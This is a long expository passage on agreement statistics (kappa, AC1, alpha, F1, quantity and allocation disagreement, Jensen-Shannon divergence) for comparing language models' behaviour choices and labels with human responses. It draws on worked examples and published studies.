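The simplest assumption is that someone who guesses picks every label equally often, which makes chance agreement 1/k for k labels. The resulting Brennan–Prediger coefficient depends only on observed agreement, Pₒ, and the number of labels, so skewed labels can't lower it. With two labels it equals 2Pₒ − 1 and is called *prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa*, or PABAK. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports PABAK beside kappa when comparing a model's decisions with human ones.

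*Gwet's AC1* rests on a more elaborate argument. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some cases and guess on others, so that only part of their agreement could be luck. The share of guesses is unknown, and Gwet estimates it from how evenly the labels are spread: a 50/50 split suggests a lot of guessing, a 95/5 split very little. If πᵢ is the average of the two sides' shares for label i, chance agreement becomes

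Pₑ = Σ πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) / (k − 1)

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that AC1's estimate of chance agreement can never exceed 0.5. In the example of the 125 people, it is only 0.05, so AC1 is 0.94, whereas the relative of kappa was −0.03.

*Krippendorff's alpha* pools the labels from both sides into one mix and calculates chance agreement from that, with a small correction for sample size. It also works with more than two raters and with missing labels. For two raters with complete data, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa when the raters' label mixes are similar, but the two measures can differ a good deal when the mixes are not, though James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures in language research, calls them equivalent in this case.

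The table applies these coefficients to the four imaginary models. The last column, macro-F1, averages separate scores for each behaviour.

| | Observed agreement | Kappa | Brennan–Prediger | AC1 | Alpha | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.46 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.005 | 0.33 |
| Always answers | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
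| Never declines | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The first two models ignore the messages, yet they score 0.26 and 0.52 on AC1. Menzner and Leidner warn that both AC1 and PABAK can be positive for raters who choose independently from the same skewed mix. If two such raters each answer 90% of the time and ask the other 10%, they agree on 82% of messages on average. Their kappa is 0, but their PABAK is 0.64 and their AC1 is 0.78. This is a serious drawback when testing whether a model responds to the situation at all, because the test needs to detect models with a fixed habit.

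Alpha has the opposite problem. It is negative for the model that always answers, because a difference between the two mixes lowers it. A researcher may want that, but it makes alpha an even less pure test of selection than kappa. The prevalence paradox also affects alpha. *RedactionBench* (2026), a paper on removing sensitive text, calculated alpha separately for text that should always be removed and text that should always be kept. Nearly all the labels within each group were the same, so alpha was low even where raw agreement was high.

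In *Measuring Agreement Using Guessing Models and Knowledge Coefficients*, Moss (2023) works out when each coefficient is correct. In the model, a judge either knows the true label or guesses, and the goal is to estimate how often two judges agree because both know it. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient is correct if all judges guess evenly among the labels, and Cohen's kappa is correct if they guess in proportion to how common the labels really are. In simulations, Brennan–Prediger usually performed best when the assumptions failed.

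This result assumes that every case has one true label. Moss has psychiatric diagnosis in mind and explicitly excludes film reviews. Choosing whether to comfort someone or ask them a question is often more like reviewing a film than diagnosing a patient, so the simulations do not show which coefficient suits conversations.

Other comparisons have favoured alternatives to kappa. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) ran many coefficients on a million two-by-two tables, called kappa "a poor estimator of agreement", and preferred the G index, which for two labels is the same as PABAK. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, recommend Bangdiwala's own B-statistic, which divides the sum of the squared diagonal counts by the sum of the products of the matching row and column totals. It moves less than kappa when the labels are skewed, but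 the model that always answers would score 0.60 on it. These comparisons favour coefficients that closely track raw agreement. That is reasonable when the raters are known to be competent, but here the aim is to measure the model's competence.

Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose their main coefficient before seeing the results and to report it alongside observed agreement and each label's share. Di Eugenio and Glass recommend reporting three numbers: Cohen's kappa, a version of kappa that pools the raters' label mixes, and 2Pₒ − 1. If the first two differ, the raters used the labels in different proportions. If the third is much higher than the others, one label probably dominates.

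### Partial credit for near misses

These coefficients, as described so far, count every disagreement equally. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit, which is useful when the labels have an order.

Take the human tutors from the previous section, who say nothing in 60 cases out of 100, hint in 30 and correct in 10. Two models each match them in 90 cases and intervene in ten where the tutors stayed silent. The first gives hints in those ten cases and the second gives corrections. Ordinary kappa is 0.82 for the first and 0.83 for the second, so the model with the more drastic errors comes out slightly ahead. Weighted kappa multiplies each disagreement by its size, both in the observed data and under chance:

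κ_w = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (chance weighted disagreement)

If a hint is one step from silence and a correction is two steps away, the values are 0.85 and 0.74. Using the squares of those distances as weights changes the values to 0.89 and 0.64. The ranking now makes sense, but the size of the gap depends on weights the researcher picked. When raters in the geospatial study disagreed about how easy models were to access, they were always one level apart, at the same boundary. Weighted kappa with squared distances was 0.912, higher than the ordinary kappa. The ordinary kappa is also useful to a reader who cares about that boundary.

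### Precision and recall for each behaviour

The clearest remedy is often to report two numbers for each behaviour instead of a single score. *Recall* is the share of situations calling for the behaviour in which the model chose it, and *precision* is the share of the model's uses of it that were in situations calling for it. Model B's recall for declining is 0.50, because it declined five of the ten messages that people declined. Its precision is 1, because it declined no other messages. Unlike kappa, these two numbers show which kind of mistake the model makes.

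F1 combines precision and recall into one score for each behaviour:

F1 = 2 × (both chose it) / (human total + model total)

Clinicians call the same quantity specific agreement. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends reporting it separately for positive and negative ratings, which explains most of the prevalence paradox. In the balanced example with 90% agreement, specific agreement is 0.90 for both answering and asking. In the skewed example, it is 0.94 for answering and 0.50 for asking. Observed agreement mostly reflects the high agreement on answering, and kappa is low because of the weaker agreement on asking.

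*Macro-F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores, so a rare behaviour counts as much as a common one. It is the only measure in the table of four models that clearly separates Model B (0.83) from the model that never declines (0.64). But it does not correct for chance, and Model A gets 0.33 without reading the messages. Powers notes that if 80% of cases are positive, someone who guesses "positive" 80% of the time gets an F1 of 0.80 for that label. Powers also objects to averaging F1 across labels, since each score has a different denominator. Scores for rare behaviours also depend heavily on single cases. People declined only ten messages, so each one moves recall for declining by ten percentage points.

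Reporting behaviours separately also helps when one reply can have several labels, such as comforting and asking. Researchers then usually record a yes or no for every label and count a shared "no" as agreement. This can inflate agreement, as Menzner and Leidner illustrate with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. People may dispute which of the two they see, but they will all agree that it is no other animal, so adding more animals to the list raises agreement without making anyone better at the task. In other work a shared "no" is valuable, as when two engineers check an aircraft against a list of possible defects.

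### What counts as a good kappa

Many papers translate kappa into words with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists the bands: values up to 0 are poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. It adds that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary but thought them useful as a guide.

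The three examples with 90% agreement have kappas of 0.80, 0.44 and −0.05, which count as substantial, moderate and poor, so these labels mean little on their own. The bands are even less suitable for other coefficients. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1, whose values are not comparable with kappa's. By these bands, the AC1 of 0.52 for the model that always answers would count as moderate agreement. The kappa between people on the same situations is a more meaningful standard.

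Language researchers long followed a stricter convention from Klaus Krippendorff, rejecting values below 0.67 and drawing firm conclusions only at 0.80 or above. Di Eugenio and Glass point out that Krippendorff offered it only as a plausible standard. In one of their examples, two coders agree on 125 of 150 cases. Cohen's kappa is 0.672, but the version that pools the two coders' label mixes gives 0.663, so the same labels pass or fail the 0.67 cutoff depending on the formula used.

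## How agreement and overall mix constrain each other

A model's totals limit how often it can agree with people. Model B asks about 25 of the 100 messages and people ask about 30, so both can ask about the same message at most 25 times. For every behaviour, the number of matches is at most the smaller of the two totals. Adding up these limits gives a ceiling on observed agreement:

Pₒ ≤ Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ)

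For Model B the ceiling is 0.60 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.90. Its agreement is also 0.90, so it could not have matched people on more messages with these totals.

The ceiling depends only on the total variation distance. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the gap between them. Across all behaviours, the half-sums add up to 1, because each side's shares add up to 1, and the half-gaps add up to the total variation. So:

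Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ) = 1 − TV(P, Q)

If a person and a model respond to the same 100 messages and the total variation between their mixes of behaviours is 0.10, they must disagree on at least ten messages. A model that agrees with the person on every message also has the same overall mix, so the total variation is 0.

### Perfect totals with almost no agreement

The reverse is far from true. Model C has the human totals but matches people as rarely as those totals permit:

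| | Model C answers | Model C asks | Model C declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People answered | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| People asked | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| People declined | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |

Model C never asks where people asked and never declines where people declined. It still matches them on 20 of the 100 messages, because the model and the people each answer 60, and at least 20 of those must overlap. Its Jensen-Shannon distance from the human overall mix is 0. Its chance agreement is 0.46, as it is for every model with these totals, so its kappa is (0.20 − 0.46) / 0.54 = −0.48. A model that copied every human choice would have the same totals and a kappa of 1. If we know only that a model has the human mix of 60, 30 and 10, its kappa could therefore be anywhere from −0.48 to 1.

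With other mixes, matching totals can guarantee more agreement or none. If both sides answer 90 messages and ask about ten, they must agree on at least 80, though kappa can still be as low as −0.11. By contrast, Auerbach and Sobel (2026) point out in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* that two judges who each grant asylum in half of their cases might always agree or never agree.

Auerbach and Sobel were responding to earlier research on American immigration courts that treated differences in grant rates as evidence that judges disagree widely. In one of those studies, grant rates ranged from 9% to 81% among 23 Los Angeles judges who had each heard at least 50 cases from Chinese applicants. Auerbach and Sobel object that rates and agreement are different things, and that inferring one from the other would be unwarranted even if courts assigned cases at random. That is too strong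 for the two most extreme judges. If they had heard similar cases, they could both have granted at most 9% and both denied at most 19%, so they would have decided at least 72% differently. But we can infer little about typical judges from this pair, and the judges may not have heard similar cases, since some may receive more of certain kinds, such as those involving minors. The objection is also right about judges with similar rates, who may disagree often without it showing in their totals.

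Each asylum case has only one judge, so nobody can directly observe how often two judges would agree. A company that compares its chatbot's logs with its staff's logs has the same problem, because each customer received a reply from only one of them. The company can calculate each overall mix of replies from the logs, but not how often the chatbot and staff would have given the same customer the same kind of reply.

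Auerbach and Sobel narrow the possible range by assuming that unrecorded evidence that makes one judge more likely to grant asylum doesn't make another less likely to do so. Agreement then can't fall below the chance level. Making the same assumption about every behaviour would raise the minimum for the 60/30/10 totals from 0.20 to 0.46. The assumption is plausible for trained judges who apply the same law, but for a language model it presupposes part of what a test of selection should measure. The better solution is to give the model the same messages that people received, which is easy with a model and usually impossible with a judge.

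### Quantity and allocation disagreement

The ceiling divides a model's disagreements into two parts. Geographers worked this out for maps, where each situation is a patch of land and the label is a category such as forest or housing. Pontius and Millones (2011), in *Death to Kappa*, recommend replacing kappa with two numbers. *Quantity disagreement* is the part that follows from the difference between the two overall mixes. It equals the total variation distance. *Allocation disagreement* is the rest, which comes from putting behaviours in the wrong situations:

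quantity disagreement = TV(P, Q)

allocation disagreement = (1 − Pₒ) − TV(P, Q)

Allocation disagreement is therefore the difference between a model's agreement and its ceiling. The table gives both parts for the models so far, along with kappa and the highest kappa that each model's totals allow.

| | Total disagreement | Quantity | Allocation | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
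| Model A | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 | 1 |
| Model C | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.48 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Never declines | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Always answers | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All of Model A's disagreement is in allocation, and all of Model B's is in quantity. In the lecture slides *Best Practices for Classification Accuracy Metrics*, Pontius calls a map with only allocation errors "perfect" for someone who wants to estimate quantities.

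With two labels, the two kinds of mistake cancel in pairs in the overall totals. The paired mistakes are allocation disagreement, and the rest are quantity disagreement. In the made-up year of rain forecasts, 38 days stayed dry after a forecast of rain, and 23 days were wet without one. Pairing 23 mistakes of each kind gives an allocation disagreement of 46 days and leaves a quantity disagreement of 15.

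The split is more revealing for the shopping assistant that Khebour and Krishnaswamy tested. Their percentages imply that it asked roughly 883 unnecessary questions and failed to ask roughly 578 necessary ones, out of 2,483 cases. Quantity disagreement is about 12% of all cases and allocation disagreement about 47%. If the assistant were told to ask less and dropped 305 of the unnecessary questions, it would ask the right number of questions overall but still make the wrong choice in about 47% of cases.

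A wrong overall mix can also lower agreement more than wrong placement does. Pontius (2000), in *Quantification Error Versus Location Error in Comparison of Categorical Maps*, tested a model that predicted where new housing would appear in the Ipswich watershed in Massachusetts between 1985 and 1991. The model predicted new housing on 8% of the land, but the true figure was 2%, so the map could be at most 94% accurate. Its actual accuracy was 91%, so better placement could have added at most three percentage points. Pontius therefore suggested improving the predicted amount first, perhaps by replacing the exponential trend used to calculate it with a straight line.

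That advice makes sense only for someone who wants to maximise the percentage correct. A map that predicted no new housing would have been correct for about 98% of the land. Pontius acknowledges that much of a high percentage correct can be due to chance, and that a scientist who cares about location may need a different measure.

When there are more than two labels, allocation disagreement has two parts, which Pontius explains in *Component intensities to relate difference by category with difference overall*. *Exchange* is a direct swap between two labels, such as asking in ten situations where people declined and declining in ten where people asked. *Shift* is the remainder, in which the errors cancel only across three or more labels. For example, a model might ask in ten situations where people answered, decline in ten where they asked, and answer in ten where they declined. The totals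 again match, but there is no direct swap between any two behaviours. Model A and Model C have exchange but no shift. A large exchange between asking and declining would suggest that the model confuses those two behaviours in particular, which is useful to anyone trying to fix it.

### Maximum kappa

The ceiling on agreement also limits kappa. Putting the highest possible agreement into Cohen's formula gives the maximum:

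κₘₐₓ = (1 − TV − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

*Interjudge agreement and the maximum value of kappa* (Umesh, Peterson and Sauber, 1989) examines this limit. The limit explains why the model that answered 50 messages had a kappa of 0.60 and the one that answered 90 had a kappa of 0.41, even though both agreed equally often with the person, who answered 70. Both models reached their agreement ceiling of 0.80, so each had the highest kappa its totals allowed, and all of their disagreement was quantity disagreement.

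Dividing kappa by its maximum shows how well a model placed its behaviours given its totals. Pontius introduced this ratio as "kappa for location". It raised the Ipswich model's score from 12% to 28%, which is still poor. The ratio is a perfect 1 for both Model B and the model that never declines, but a helpline would be wrong to conclude that the latter made no mistakes, because the ratio is designed to ignore errors in the totals. Readers therefore need to see it next to the quantity disagreement. For the model that always answers, the ratio is undefined because kappa and its maximum are both zero.

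Berns, Volz and colleagues (2024), in *Not All the Same*, subtracted kappa from its maximum instead of dividing kappa by it. They asked 456 people which of two video game levels looked more like a third, and compared the choices with those of 12 automated similarity measures. They reported kappa, that difference, and quantity and allocation disagreement. DreamSim, an image model that its developers had tuned on human similarity judgements, did best overall, but the researchers admit that the results are hard to interpret across all the statistics and conditions.

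### Should the two disagreements replace kappa?

Pontius first argued for improving kappa and later for abandoning it. In 2000 he accepted the standard version when researchers don't control the category totals, as in a study of smoking and respiratory illness. A mapping model is different because it is also meant to get the amount of each land type right. He argued that kappa gives too little credit for correct amounts, penalises wrong amounts too weakly, and does not separate either from errors of location.

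In 2011 Pontius and Millones called five versions of kappa, some of which Pontius had invented, "useless, misleading and/or flawed" for the practical uses they had seen in remote sensing. Foody (2020) similarly concludes in *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient* that the usual arguments for kappa either fail or apply equally well to simpler measures, and that researchers should publish the full table and the accuracy for each category.

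Researchers who cite *Death to Kappa* have only partly followed its recommendations to avoid kappa and report the two disagreements. Pontius, Francis and Millones (2025), in *A call to interpret disagreement components during classification assessment*, examined 200 articles that cite the paper. A quarter followed both recommendations, a quarter followed neither, and half followed only one. Pontius found one article that cites *Death to Kappa* as support for calling kappa "an excellent statistical parameter".

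Auerbach and Sobel also reject corrections for chance. Two people would label cases independently only if the cases had no shared features that either of them used. Since this is unlikely, they see no reason to use independence as the baseline. They add that kappa and observed agreement can rank the same pairs differently.

Two of their tables show an extreme case. In the first, a person answers 90 of 100 messages, a model answers only ten, and they agree on 20, the most those totals allow. Chance agreement is 0.18, so kappa is 0.02. In the second, the person and the model each answer 90 messages but choose which ones independently, so they agree on 82 on average and kappa is 0. Kappa is slightly higher for the pair that agrees on only 20 messages.

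This ranking is strange, but both kappas are close to 0, and neither model would be much use for deciding when to ask. The objection about independence is also weaker for language models than for judges, because we can ask how well a model would score if it ignored its input, even if we don't believe that it does.

Quantity and allocation disagreement can't reliably reveal on their own that a model treats every message alike. A model that always answers has an allocation disagreement of 0, the best possible value, because its totals allow only one arrangement of behaviours. Allocation disagreement can also be low because the mix is lopsided. If people answer 95 messages out of 100 and a model answers 95 chosen at random, its allocation disagreement averages only 0.095. Kappa is 0 for the first model and averages 0 for the second.

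Foody's alternative would also detect the model that always answers, since that model's recall for asking and declining is 0. For a language model, the split is most useful for diagnosing what went wrong, after kappa or the recall for each behaviour has shown whether the model responds to the situation at all.

### Why pooling can only hide differences

So far, each side has had one label per message. With many human responses and many model samples for each message, researchers can compare the two distributions message by message, or pool everything and compare the overall mixes. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, pooling never gives the larger result:

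JSD(P, Q) ≤ (1/n) Σ JSD(Pₛ, Qₛ)

Here Pₛ and Qₛ are the human and model distributions for situation s, and n is the number of situations.

The guessing game from the discussion of overall mixes shows why. Suppose each label now comes from a response to a randomly drawn message. If the player sees only the label, the average information the label gives about the coin is the overall divergence. If the player also sees the message, the average is the mean of the divergences for individual messages. The message alone gives no clue about the coin, because people and the model respond to the same messages. But a player who sees both can ignore the message, so seeing it can't reduce the information available.

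The divergence between two averages is never greater than the average of the divergences, a property called *joint convexity*. Kullback-Leibler divergence has this property, and Jensen-Shannon divergence inherits it because the midpoint of the two overall mixes is the average of the midpoints for the separate messages.

Suppose 80% of people ask a question in response to one message and 20% do in response to another, while the model asks 60% and 40% of the time. People and the model both ask half the time overall, so the overall divergence is 0, but the divergence for each message is 0.035 bits. If everyone asks in response to the first message and nobody does in response to the second, and the model does the reverse, the overall divergence is still 0, but the average per-message divergence is 1 bit, the maximum.

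The rule about agreement and totals is the special case where each side gives each message one label. The total variation for a message is then 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't, so its average over messages is the share of disagreements. Because total variation is jointly convex, the total variation between the overall mixes can't exceed that share, which gives the same ceiling on agreement as before.

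The inequality can fail for the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence. Suppose that people and a model both always answer one message, but for another message people always ask and the model always declines. The divergences for the two messages are 0 and 1, so their average is 0.5, and the overall divergence is also 0.5. The distances are also 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, but the overall distance is √0.5, or about 0.71, so pooling makes the distance larger. A researcher can preserve the inequality by averaging the divergences before taking the square root.

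The guarantee also requires both sides to face the same situations in the same proportions. Suppose people and a model both ask about every unclear message and never about a clear one. If 20% of the people's messages are unclear but 50% of the model's are, the people will ask 20% of the time and the model 50%, even though they treat each kind of message identically. Auerbach and Sobel avoid comparing different immigration courts for this reason. Judges in Orlando granted 76% of Chinese applications and judges in Atlanta only 7%, but the applicants in the two cities may have had different kinds of cases.

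Small samples inflate the divergence, so a gap between the pooled and per-message scores can also appear when there is no hidden difference. With three behaviours and ten responses per side for each message, two groups with identical habits would have an average per-message divergence of roughly 0.07 bits, by the approximation given earlier. Pooling 100 such messages reduces it to about 0.0007 bits. Researchers should compare two groups of people in the same way before concluding that pooling has hidden a difference in the model's behaviour.

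### Errors that cancel, until the situations change

Statisticians have studied cancelling errors most closely in *quantification*, the task of estimating how common each category is in a collection. The obvious method is to classify every item and count the results.

Suppose 30 of 100 messages are unclear. A classifier correctly flags 20 of them, misses 10, and wrongly flags 10 of the 70 clear ones. Its errors cancel, as Model A's did, so it reports exactly 30 unclear messages.

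This balance depends on how many messages are unclear. If p is the true share and the classifier's habits stay the same, it will report

reported share = p × (share of unclear messages flagged) + (1 − p) × (share of clear messages flagged)

The classifier flags two-thirds of unclear messages and one-seventh of clear ones. If 60 of the next 100 messages are unclear, it will miss about 20 of those and wrongly flag about six of the others, so the errors no longer cancel. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* shows that the error in the estimated share grows linearly as the true share moves away from the point where the errors cancel. Its example is a classifier that uses flight data to distinguish two species of mosquito.

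The same calculation works for models that decide when to ask. In this table, the unclear messages are those where people would ask, and each model behaves as it did on the original 100 messages.

| Unclear messages out of 100 | Model A asks | Classifier flags | Model B asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 8 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| 60 | 30 | 46 | 50 |

Model A matched the totals exactly on the original mix but is off by 20 or 30 when the mix changes. Model B was off by five originally but is the closest of the three on both new mixes. Good selection therefore keeps the totals close when the messages change, while matching totals without it may be an accident of one test set. A developer who sees only the original test would pick the wrong model for predicting how often users will get a question next month.

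If the classifier's habits are known, its count is easy to correct by solving the equation for p:

p = (reported share − share of clear flagged) / (share of unclear flagged − share of clear flagged)

For the count of 46, the correction recovers the true 60%. Model A asks a question in response to 30% of unclear messages and 30% of clear ones, so the denominator is 0 and the correction can't be calculated. Because the two rates are equal, Model A's total can't be used to estimate how many messages were unclear.

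The correction assumes what statisticians call *prior probability shift*, meaning that the categories become more or less common but the items within each category don't change in character. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, use a slightly weaker version, which requires only that the classifier's scores within each category keep the same distribution. One of their applications uses the virus's genetic sequences to estimate how many HIV samples resist an antibody. The assumption can easily fail in conversations. If new users write unclear messages that look clear, the classifier will catch fewer than two-thirds of them, and a correction based on the old rate will underestimate how common unclear messages are.

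Organisers of quantification contests test for this kind of fragility by deliberately varying the mix. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2021) describes a contest in which each task had 5,000 test samples of Amazon reviews, and the organisers drew the share of each category at random from all possible combinations. Researchers could test a model's behaviour in the same way, by using human labels to build sets of messages in which people asked 10%, 30% or 60% of the time. Model A would ask in response to about 30% of the messages in all three sets.

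## When people disagree about the right behaviour

Most of the comparisons so far used one human label per message. Another person might have responded differently, so that label is one sample from the distribution of human responses to that situation, and not necessarily the right answer. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each reply in a set of conversations, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the replies.

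A majority vote among a few people doesn't fully solve this. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) cites an earlier project in which 100 people judged, for each of many sentence pairs, whether one sentence follows from the other. The majority of these 100 labels differed from the original label for 25% of the pairs from one collection and 32% from another. Because the project selected which pairs to relabel, these rates may not hold for language tasks in general.

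### Majority choice and faithful imitation

Suppose that in half of all situations 90% of people ask a question and 10% answer, and in the other half the proportions are reversed. One model, the *majority chooser*, always does what most people do in each situation. Another, the *faithful simulator*, asks exactly as often as people do in each situation.

The majority chooser matches a randomly drawn person 90% of the time. Both ask half the time overall, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. The faithful simulator and a random person both make the common choice in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both make the rare one in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so their agreement is 0.82 and kappa is 0.64.

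| | Asks overall | Agreement with one person | Kappa | Average per-situation divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority chooser | 50% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.052 |
| Faithful simulator | 50% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Coin tosser | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.147 |

The coin tosser, the faithful simulator and the majority chooser all match the overall human mix of behaviours. Kappa reveals that the coin tosser ignores the situation, but it ranks the faithful simulator below the majority chooser. Only the last column shows that the simulator behaves exactly as people do.

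The same result holds for any number of behaviours. If pᵢ and qᵢ are now the human and model shares for behaviour i within one situation, their expected agreement is Σ pᵢqᵢ. This is a weighted average of the human shares, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A model gets the most agreement by always choosing the most common behaviour, even if only 51% of people choose it. A developer who picks models by their agreement with individual people will therefore favour models whose choices don't show how much people disagree.

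The majority chooser has the right overall mix here only because the example is symmetrical. If 30% of people asked in every situation, the majority chooser would never ask.

Which model is better depends on what it is used for. Someone who wants to simulate a population needs the faithful simulator. The user of an assistant may well prefer the majority chooser, because the simulator gives one user in ten the response that most people would avoid.

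Measuring how well a model matches people in each situation requires several human labels per situation. With only one label, the average total variation distance equals the rate of disagreement, which is 0.10 for the majority chooser and 0.18 for the simulator, so the majority chooser still wrongly ranks ahead. In this example, the simulator's average distance is lower than the majority chooser's only when at least seven people label each situation, even if we know exactly how often the model chooses each behaviour.

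The *Brier score* needs fewer people. It is the squared difference between the probability a model gives to a behaviour and what a person did, counted as 1 if they chose that behaviour and 0 if they didn't. Even with one person per situation, the simulator scores 0.09 and the majority chooser 0.10 (lower is better). But the score requires the model's probabilities, which usually means sampling many responses. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) uses majority labels for questions on which people largely agree, and the Brier score and Jensen-Shannon divergence for the rest.

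A model that gives one fixed label can't match a split among annotators. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, three annotators labelled each comment, so contested comments split two to one. A single label amounts to a split of 100% to 0%, so it is off by at least 33 percentage points on each share.

### What a split can mean

The same split in people's responses can have different causes. Suppose that for each of two messages, 60% of people answer and 40% ask a question. For the first message, everyone thinks either response is fine and picks one. For the second, 60% think only answering is acceptable, and 40% think only asking is. A model that asks would satisfy everyone in the first case but only 40% of people in the second, even though the distribution of responses is the same for both.

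Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate three sources of variation in ratings: real differences of interpretation, lapses of attention, and the effect of forcing raters to choose one option when they find several reasonable. They propose letting raters select every option they consider reasonable. When they tested five commercial models on rating text for toxicity, choosing a model by the usual method, which compares its ratings with one correct label per item, led to a model that performed 34% worse than the one chosen by their approach.

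Vague instructions also create disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies with three human coders, 165 crowd workers and 13 language models. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague set of coding rules, people agreed more with one another and with the models. Similarly, in studies of behaviour, if readers can't agree whether a reply counts as a clarifying question, the human labels will look divided even if everyone would have written the same reply.

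### Google's study of social dilemmas

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, compared 25 models with people, both where people agree and where they don't. They studied four traits: empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They turned 155 statements from psychological questionnaires into general advice and had a language model write 16 dilemmas for each. In each dilemma, a user asks which of two actions to take, and one action expresses the trait.

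Three reviewers checked each dilemma, and 2,262 passed. For each of these, ten people from a pool of 550 chose the better action. The researchers sampled 20 free-text responses from every model and used another model to identify which action each response recommended. The researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand and agreed with all of them.

They used two measures. The *distributional gap* is the difference between the share of people and the share of model responses that favour the trait. With two options, this is the total variation distance for that situation. *Directional alignment* is the percentage of dilemmas in which the model and the people lean the same way, regardless of how strongly. The majority chooser and the faithful simulator would both score 100% on directional alignment, and so would a model that favoured the common choice only 51% of the time.

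The researchers calculated directional alignment only where at least 80% of people agreed. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) report in a blog post that the large and commercial models scored close to perfect when all ten people agreed. When agreement was between 80% and 90%, these models scored only in the low to mid 80s, and models with fewer than 25 billion parameters often did little better than chance.

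Small human samples explain little of this shortfall. If every true split is equally likely beforehand, the majority in an eight-to-two vote differs from the majority in the wider population only about 3% of the time.

In some mismatches, the model recommended what nearly everyone advised against. One user had five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland but hadn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people advised waiting, but Grok 4 said to book. Another user managed a team that feared layoffs and was just as scared as they were. Nine in ten people advised hiding the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it.

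Where people were evenly divided, many models had a distributional gap close to 50 percentage points, the largest possible. On average, more than 91% of a model's 20 responses recommended the same action. Switching to another assistant would not help much, because different models also tended to agree with each other. Among single responses from ten models from different families, at least 83% favoured the same action on average, however divided people were.

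These figures need a correction for chance, because a small sample from an even split is rarely exactly even. Twenty responses from a balanced model would show about 59% agreement on average, and ten balanced models would show about 62%. The observed figures are far higher.

The instructions also affected the results by telling models to recommend exactly one action in no more than two sentences. They did this because most models otherwise often said that both options were possible. A user who gets an ordinary, longer reply may therefore see more of both sides than these results suggest. People could say that neither action was better, though they did so in only 7% of their votes. But the instructions didn't require a model to recommend the same action 20 times, so they don't explain why the responses were so uniform. The raters were mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, and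 people elsewhere may divide differently.

Taubenfeld and colleagues treat the gap as a diagnostic and do not argue that an assistant should sample its advice from the population. Users value consistent advice, but a model that always takes one side of an evenly balanced dilemma will push millions of users in the same direction.

### Emotion labels and panels of models

A similar lack of variety appears when models label text. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 Reddit comments that three to five people each had labelled with emotions such as gratitude or annoyance. They sampled 40 responses per comment from four small or inexpensive models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the models' labels and people's, averaged over comments, was between 0.45 and 0.59 bits. An older,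 much smaller model trained on this dataset came closer, at 0.30.

The models' labels also only weakly reflected which comments divide people. The correlation between the spread of people's labels and the spread of the model's labels was only 0.20 to 0.24 for the four models, compared with 0.47 for the specially trained one. Making the sampling more random brought all four models' labels closer to people's, but by different amounts. From the lowest setting to the highest, GPT-5.4-mini's divergence from people's labels fell only from 0.575 to 0.554, while Qwen3-8B's fell from 0.547 to 0.454. Qwen3-8B's correlation with people on the spread of labels also rose from 0.11 to 0.21.

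Divergence was largest for comments on which no two annotators agreed. Part of this divergence is probably noise, because three to five people give only a rough estimate of a wide spread of opinion. A second group of annotators would also differ most from the first on these comments. But even when all the annotators agreed, the four models had divergences of 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for the trained model. Much of the gap therefore comes from choosing the wrong emotion rather than failing to reproduce disagreement.

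Qwen3-8B had the lowest divergence of the four models, but Inoshita and colleagues attribute this to its cautious leaning towards "neutral", which avoided large errors. Even per-situation divergence can therefore be misleading, because it can favour a cautious model.

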